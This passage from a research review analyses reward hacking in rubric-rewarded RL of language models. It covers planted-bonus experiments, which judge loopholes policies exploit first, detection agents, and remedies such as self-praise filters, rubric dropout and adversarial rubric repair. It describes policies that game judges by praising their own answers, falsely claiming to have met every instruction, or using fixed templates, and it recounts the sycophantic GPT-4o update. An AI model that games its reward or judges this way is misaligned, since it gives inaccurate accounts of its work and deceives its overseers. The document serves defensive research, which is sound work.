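Wang and colleagues say that the relationship holds at every bonus size, but at 0.3 and 1.0 the policy exploited the feature with the lower odds ratio much earlier. The same is true at all three sizes if the odds ratios come from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60.

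The association also looks too weak to cause such long delays. If half of all other responses succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of self-praising ones do. Even if each failure lowered the reward by a full point, self-praise would lose 0.15 points on average and gain 0.5. GRPO should therefore tend to reinforce self-praise whenever it appears in only some of a group's responses. An onset at step 478 more likely means that self-praise seldom appeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why two settings produced no hacking, and an odds ratio doesn't measure rarity.

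### How quickly a feature spreads

The paper defines "exploitability" as how fast the shortcut spreads once the policy has found it. In five of the six hacked runs, the shortcut's prevalence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the run with the format feature.

To find out why, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature on request, with 300 trials per feature. It succeeded 100% of the time for words, 98.67% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. A policy would plausibly be slow to adopt a structure it often gets wrong. But format was the only feature adopted slowly, so anything else unusual about it could explain the delay equally well.

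With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the format shortcut took 140, 140 and 143 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the pace depends on difficulty rather than the size of the reward. But if more than tripling the bonus barely changed how fast the shortcut spread, the bonus may not be the cause. The clean judge might give higher scores to three-part answers. Counting such answers in the run without a bonus would test this.

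The health policy clearly responded to the bonus for words. The word shortcut passed 20% prevalence at step 139 with the smallest bonus, step 93 with the middle one and step 80 with the largest. The format shortcut passed 20% at nearly the same step with all three bonuses (171, 171 and 169), so its earlier onset with larger bonuses may come from how onset is defined. A bonus of 0.3 creates a gap of 0.10 only when a third of outputs earn it, but a bonus of 1.0 does so when a tenth earn it. If the researchers kept the same thresholds, a larger bonus would make onset earlier even if the shortcut were no more common.

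### Flaws that judges already have

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests the role of frequency more directly, using flaws that nobody planted. The judges compare a maths answer with a reference and give a reward of 0 or 1. Some accept worthless responses, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

Only 19 of the 174,760 responses from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fell into any of the 14 families of worthless response under study. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce responses from each family at a chosen rate before starting GRPO. They planted the behaviour in the policy instead of the bias in the judge.

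The experiments use "exposure" to predict which flaw the policy will exploit first. Exposure is the rate at which the policy produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. For example, if 4% of responses contain a pattern and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, about 6 of the 256 responses in each training step earn a reward through it. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The first pattern exploited had the highest acceptance rate in six of those runs and the highest production rate in two.

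CHERRL's second judge should reward its feature nearly every time, so exposure there would depend almost entirely on how often the policy writes the feature. That explains both the late onsets and the two settings without hacking more simply than the odds ratio does. The two explanations can also be combined. A second score from Lyu and colleagues accounts for how often the judge accepts the policy's other responses. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did. By the same logic, a feature that tends to appear in poor answers gains less from its bonus.

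All the exploitation in this study happened on hard prompts. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early responses to those prompts, so an accepted exploit got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy prompts. This difference may be smaller under a rubric with partial credit, which gives a weak honest answer some reward. The study used only one small policy, and the runs without seeded patterns produced no exploitation in 300 steps.

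*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial rate of hacking in coding tasks did not by itself determine when the onset occurred, and that the onset varied substantially between repeated runs. Each CHERRL onset comes from a single run, so the order of the three earliest could easily change in repeat runs. A difference as large as that between steps 68 and 478 is less likely to be due to chance.

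### An agent that reads the training logs

Knowing when hacking began also lets researchers test methods for detecting it. Wang and colleagues built an agent, RHDA, that reads a run's prompts, rubrics, outputs and total rewards, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how common that shortcut is at different training steps and narrows down when it began to spread.

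They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on several models, and with a simple monitor that reads three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows the total errors over the six hacked runs.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Total distance outside the ranges (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
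| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Simple monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |

The best version of RHDA was within 16 steps of the onset in five runs. It was 82 steps late on the format run, though still inside that run's wide range. The same model did worse inside Claude Code, which suggests that RHDA's tools and procedure helped. RHDA also costs only about five cents per run.

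With Qwen3.5-397B, RHDA dated the start of self-praise on health prompts to within one step but misidentified it as a formatting template. That description would lead a developer to look for the wrong flaw in the judge.

RHDA's accuracy on new runs could be lower. The researchers had tried an earlier version, with a different model, on the run that rewarded "empower", so the test was not entirely independent of the agent's development. RHDA also reads the log after training has finished, when the shortcut is most obvious. A developer who wants to stop a run in time would have to detect the shortcut from the early steps alone.

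The most serious gap is that Wang and colleagues did not measure a false-alarm rate, since they scored RHDA only on runs in which hacking had occurred. Ordinary training also changes a policy's style, and an agent looking for a shortcut might mistake that change for hacking. They could have used the two settings without hacking and the two clean runs as a first test.

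## Developers' reports and trials of remedies

In the runs with a planted bonus, self-praise took more than 450 steps to become common. Developers have also seen self-praise in ordinary training without such a bonus.

### Answers that praise themselves

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on instruction following, creative writing and empathetic conversation. In early runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers collected responses with unusually high rewards, looked for recurring tricks, and built a filter for the later stages of training. The filter gives a score of zero to any response that opens by complimenting the user's question or contains a statement that the response itself is good.

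The paper calls the filter deterministic, but the version it prints is a prompt for a language model, which can make mistakes. The prompt also checks only the first sentence for compliments, so a policy could move the compliment to the second sentence and keep its score.

Under GRPO, the effect of this filter depends on how common self-praise already is. If 15 of the 16 responses in a group contain self-praise, the remaining one gets an advantage of +3.87 as long as it scores above zero, even if it is poor. If all 16 contain it, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Such a filter is therefore most useful before self-praise has spread to nearly every response.

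Huang and colleagues report that the filter made training more stable and let them train for longer. They give no figures for this and describe no matching run without the filter.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick when it was trained to follow complicated instructions. Some responses misled the judge with claims such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd additions, such as wordy self-evaluation, and its last sentence must be complete.

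Their reward is 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a response that fails either of the new criteria gets no reward. The same criteria would have much less effect in an ordinary weighted sum. In a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, failing one lowers the score by about 3% of the maximum, so self-praise that led the response to pass two other criteria would still raise the score.

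He and colleagues write that the new criteria "fully address this issue", but their evidence is a comparison of example responses. In one example, the user asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained without the new criteria follows each joke with a note on the requirements it meets, then revises and repeats the whole set. The policy trained with them writes five jokes and stops. Its response is clearly better for the reader without the self-praise and repetition, but it follows the instruction about fruit and vegetables no better. All five jokes involve them, compared with four of the five in the other response.

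The team also trained a better judge by fine-tuning Llama 4 Maverick on experts' verdicts, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for agreeing with the experts. Its agreement with people, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. A policy trained against the original judge wrote a party invitation, then counted its exclamation marks and rewrote the text over and over. The policy trained against the improved judge wrote one clean invitation, but used ten exclamation marks when the user had allowed five.

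With all these changes, the share of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The contribution of the two new criteria is unknown because there is no benchmark result for a run without them. The team also compared reward rules, and the all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for a reward equal to the share of criteria met. The reported average for a mixture of the two is 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%. The benchmark counts a response only if it meets every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

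*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a way to measure how much reward responses earn by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The researchers searched training responses for phrases that made such claims. Qwen3-32B then graded the matching responses again, with instructions not to reward a claim on its own and to quote the text that supported each score. A keyword search will miss self-praise in unexpected wording, so the researchers applied a similar check to every response in their smaller evaluation sets. After 600 steps of one run, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so only length penalties and other reward terms could still guide the policy in those groups.

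Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) includes nearly the same rules as Huang and colleagues' filter. Responses may not open with praise for the user or the question, or explain their own merits. The report warns that its rules may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. Developers also guard against other tricks. Yu and colleagues, for example, treat repetitive text and inconsistent language as critical violations.

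*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) is unusual because it includes a human evaluation. The model learned to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the starting model judged them. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70% of research goals. This is good evidence that rubric training can improve answers even without a stronger judge. Because the experts compared the trained model only with the starting model, the result doesn't show which part of the method kept reward hacking under control.

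Developers choose which incidents to describe, and they have more reason to publish a problem they believe they have solved. Self-praise is probably a common result of this kind of training, since separate teams saw a need to guard against it. But it is hard to tell how much any filter helped without a second run that differs only in the filter.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a publicly released model trained with a misleading reward involved user feedback rather than a rubric. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was too flattering and agreeable, and it began withdrawing the update within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting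 flattery.

OpenAI's usual evaluations and its trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users can like a flattering answer that gives bad advice, so ratings of single answers, like rubric scores, are a proxy for usefulness. The case is weaker evidence about rubrics, because nobody had listed criteria for the model to exploit. But it does show that adding one reward can undo the effect of another, which can also happen when a developer adds criteria to a weighted sum.

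### Leaving out criteria at random

Filters only catch tricks that someone has already noticed. Yang and colleagues developed rubric dropout to make all shortcuts less reliable, including unknown ones. At each training step, the method leaves out a random share of a rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the weighted score from the rest. A policy that has learned to satisfy "well organised" with a fixed template gets no reward for it on steps that leave out that criterion. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so dropout needs no extra judge calls.

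The program must leave out the same criteria for every response to a prompt. Suppose two responses are copies of response C in the patient example, which misses the diagnosis but meets the other three criteria. If the program leaves out the diagnosis for the first copy and the warning signs for the second, the first scores 1.00 and the second 0.55. GRPO would then reinforce the first and discourage the second, although they are identical. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using the prompt's identifier and the step number, which are the same for the whole group, to choose which criteria to leave out.

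The table shows the advantages of the four patient responses when the program leaves out one criterion for the whole group.

| Response | Full rubric | Without diagnosis | Without warning signs | Without plain language | Without false reassurance | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.27 | +0.78 | +1.27 | +1.38 | +1.22 | +1.16 |
| B | −0.27 | −0.99 | +0.22 | −0.32 | +0.44 | −0.16 |
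| C | +0.44 | +1.19 | +0.04 | +0.32 | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| D | −1.45 | −0.99 | −1.53 | −1.38 | −1.51 | −1.35 |

On average, the advantages stay close to those from the full rubric, so dropout doesn't correct the rubric's error of scoring C above B. It can also make an individual update worse. When dropout removes the diagnosis from the rubric, C gets the largest advantage in the group, and B's is no higher than D's. The paper suggests that future versions could exempt criteria that are too important to drop.

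### Does dropout reduce hacking?

Yang and colleagues compared dropout with the ordinary runs whose held-out scores rose and then fell. These are the average scores from the held-out judge over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy | Medicine: none / 30% / 50% dropped | Science: none / 30% / 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |
| 4 billion parameters | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
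| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Most of these results come from single runs, however, and the one repeated setting shows that chance can change the score considerably. With half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gain of up to 3 points in medicine reported in the paper's abstract comes from the better of these two runs. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science policy are less likely to be due to chance.

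Scores still fell after their peaks with dropout. Between its peak and step 600, the largest science policy lost 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores barely changed in medicine (31.2 without dropout, 31.5 with it) and rose from 67.5 to 69.8 in science. Dropout therefore mainly protects developers who train for too long. A developer who could find the peak would do better to stop there without dropout than to train to the end with it.

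Dropping criteria during training also leaves most of the false credit in place. At step 600, 43.4% of all science criteria received false credit, meaning that the training judge passed them and the held-out judge failed them. Dropping half the criteria during training reduced this share to 34.7%. Criteria that ask for substance improved most. For example, the held-out judge passed 55.9% of criteria about comparisons, up from 41.9%. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, the same dropout rate did not improve results on those criteria.

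Yang and colleagues' explanation is that dropout adds noise, and that it adds most to responses whose lead depends on one criterion. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the variance of response $i$'s lead over the group average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,(c_{ij}-p_j)^2$$

Suppose two responses each lead by 1 point, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both have an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. This noise may slow general improvement less than it slows the learning of a trick that satisfies one criterion.

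The researchers treat this only as an intuition. Random noise should largely cancel over hundreds of steps, so a shortcut that keeps earning points would still be reinforced nearly as much in total. Dropout may instead just slow late training. When the responses in a group differ on only one criterion, dropping that criterion ties their scores and produces no update, so a 50% dropout rate would halve the number of such updates.

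Some evidence suggests that dropout does more than slow training. When the training judge's false credit reached 40% of medical criteria, the largest policy had a held-out score of 31.3 with dropout and 28.5 without it. In science, the scores at 35% false credit were 52.5 and 50.8. The advantage also lasted through two full passes over the data. But each condition had only one run, and a run with a lower learning rate would test this more directly.

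The best dropout rate is uncertain too. In medicine, late scores were 28.7 at 20% dropout, 29.2 at 30%, 28.5 at 40%, 30.1 at 50% and 27.7 at 60%, compared with 28.2 without dropout. These differences are no larger than the gap between the two repeated runs.

Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which does nearly the opposite by giving more weight to criteria that separate the current responses. It scored 27.0 late in the medical run, below ordinary training, and had the most false credit. They suggest that POW3R puts extra weight on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. This wasn't a full test of POW3R, because they left out its smoothing and the rubrics had no category labels. Without those labels, this version shifted weight among all the criteria in each rubric and could not balance the categories against one another.

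### Dropping near-duplicates together

Random dropout often fails to remove a requirement that several criteria repeat. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement is removed 50% of the time.

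One medical rubric in the training data has 16 criteria for a prompt that asks only for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three criteria concern the peak age or the main age range, and three concern the upper age limit. One criterion requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and another requires two technical names for the injury to appear at least twice each. Two more ask for a brief, focused answer.

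A policy can meet most of these criteria honestly and still write a bad answer to a simple question. The same is true of a science rubric about rolling a die, which requires at least four numbered sections with headings. The headings that filled the late science answers may therefore have come partly from the rubrics' requirements, not only from the judge's errors. With dropout, such requirements still apply some of the time.

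Block dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout for every policy size in both fields, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is again from the repeated medical setting, where the paper compares only the later run of each method. Block dropout scored 25.9 in that run and ordinary dropout scored 23.1, but in the earlier runs ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2 against 25.1. The gains in all five other settings are better evidence, although they all come from the method's developers.

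### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to repair a rubric before a policy can exploit it. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written from the prompt alone and then repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. A judge checks that the answer really gets full marks.
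3. A second judge, which can't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model changes the rubric to catch the defect. The first judge confirms that the bad answer now loses points, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still there.

In the paper's example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. The attacker writes that Paris is the capital and is in Asia, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

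The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Accuracy averaged 77.1% across nine tests with RubricArmor's rubrics and 70.1% with the original rubrics. The method from *Chasing the Tail*, which draws criteria from differences between excellent responses, came second with 74.0%. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a bad answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that passed the rubric but didn't try to make them bad. Writing a concrete bad answer seems to matter. The gain didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria in one set of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

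RubricArmor's gain in accuracy depends on the model that writes the rubric. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult response pairs, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. The same model also serves as attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer. If it lacks the facts needed to identify a false claim, it is unlikely to catch the error in any of these roles.

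The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies on 2,000 real user prompts. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, followed by HealthBench-Hard scores. GPT-4.1 judged both.

| Policy | Before training | Original rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 / 25.2 | 18.2 / 25.4 | 22.8 / 26.1 | 24.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 / 28.9 | 30.2 / 29.6 | 31.9 / 30.0 | 33.6 / 32.2 |
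| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 / 35.3 | 41.7 / 36.0 | 41.9 / 36.9 | 42.4 / 37.9 |

RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks, usually by a small margin. It led on every score adjusted for length or style, so longer answers probably don't explain the gains. The table is also an outside test of *Chasing the Tail*, whose rubrics improved on the original ones in all six comparisons shown.

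These results are weak evidence about hacking, and the paper calls the evidence indirect. With 128 prompts per batch and three passes through the data, each policy received only about 47 updates. In the ordinary runs described earlier, held-out scores typically peaked after 200 steps or more, so these policies may not have trained long enough to exploit either kind of rubric. A better test would continue training for several hundred steps and track scores from both the training judge and a stronger judge.

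### Revising the rubric during training

An attacker model can only predict what the policy will do, so the alternative is to monitor the policy itself and revise the rubric when the policy exploits it. *CARE* (2026) compares the policy's responses with a trusted "anchor" response. If a response scores about as well as the anchor but is much worse, either a criterion has a loophole and needs rewriting, or no criterion covers the new behaviour and one needs to be added.

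*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) takes the second approach. During training, a model compares the current policy's responses with reference responses and turns the differences into new criteria. The paper reports gains of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics. This result compares fixed and changing rubrics directly, but the higher benchmark scores could come from more informative criteria, less reward hacking, or both.

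*DR Tulu* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the idea to long research reports. A model writes new criteria after comparing several of the policy's responses, and the system keeps those that best separate the responses. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model outperformed other open models for this kind of research. That comparison is between finished systems, so it gives little evidence of what the changing rubrics contributed. Like weighting by variation, this selection can favour criteria that the judge marks almost at random.

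Yang, Zhang and colleagues object that these methods react only to behaviour the policy has already shown. Some bad updates will therefore happen before the rubric changes. But monitoring the policy can reveal tricks that no attacker thought of, so the two approaches should work well together.

Changing the rubric also makes training harder to monitor. GRPO can still work with a new rubric as long as the same rubric applies to every response in a group. But the average reward may rise or fall just because the rubric became easier or stricter, so a developer needs a fixed test to tell whether the policy is improving.

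### Knowing when to stop

The simplest remedy for a late decline is to stop training before it begins, but it is hard to find the peak without having a stronger judge grade every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues used three judges on 300 prompts, with about 26 criteria per prompt, which comes to over 23,000 verdicts per checkpoint.

They propose a measure that needs no judge, called the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those responses with the rubric and without it. If $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$ and $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token in the two cases, the gap is

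$$\Delta=\mathrm{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{prompt}}-\ell_{\text{rubric}}\big)$$

For example, if the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.30, which means a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if it could see it.

In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the held-out panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. When the weak judge was used for training, its own score did not help locate the panel's peak, because it kept rising until the end of the run or nearly the end.

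The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the panel's improvement came early, and any measure that rises early and then levels off will correlate well with it. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but only the two weak-judge runs peaked in the middle of training. In those runs the panel's score fell by less than two points afterwards, so misplacing the peak by 100 steps would have made little difference to the score. In Yang and colleagues' largest science run, which lost over 20 points in about 400 steps, the same error could lower the score by about five points. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the gap on a decline that steep.

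The gap could also be misleading if the policy stops responding to its instructions, because a policy that writes the same template with or without the rubric would have a gap close to zero, however bad the template is. Late in the science runs, answers were moving toward such a template.

Since the measure depends on the rubric, it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In both strong-judge runs, the gap kept moving towards zero until the last checkpoint. A developer who relied on the measure would have trained to the end and kept a model whose answers were worse than the starting model's when judged without the rubric.
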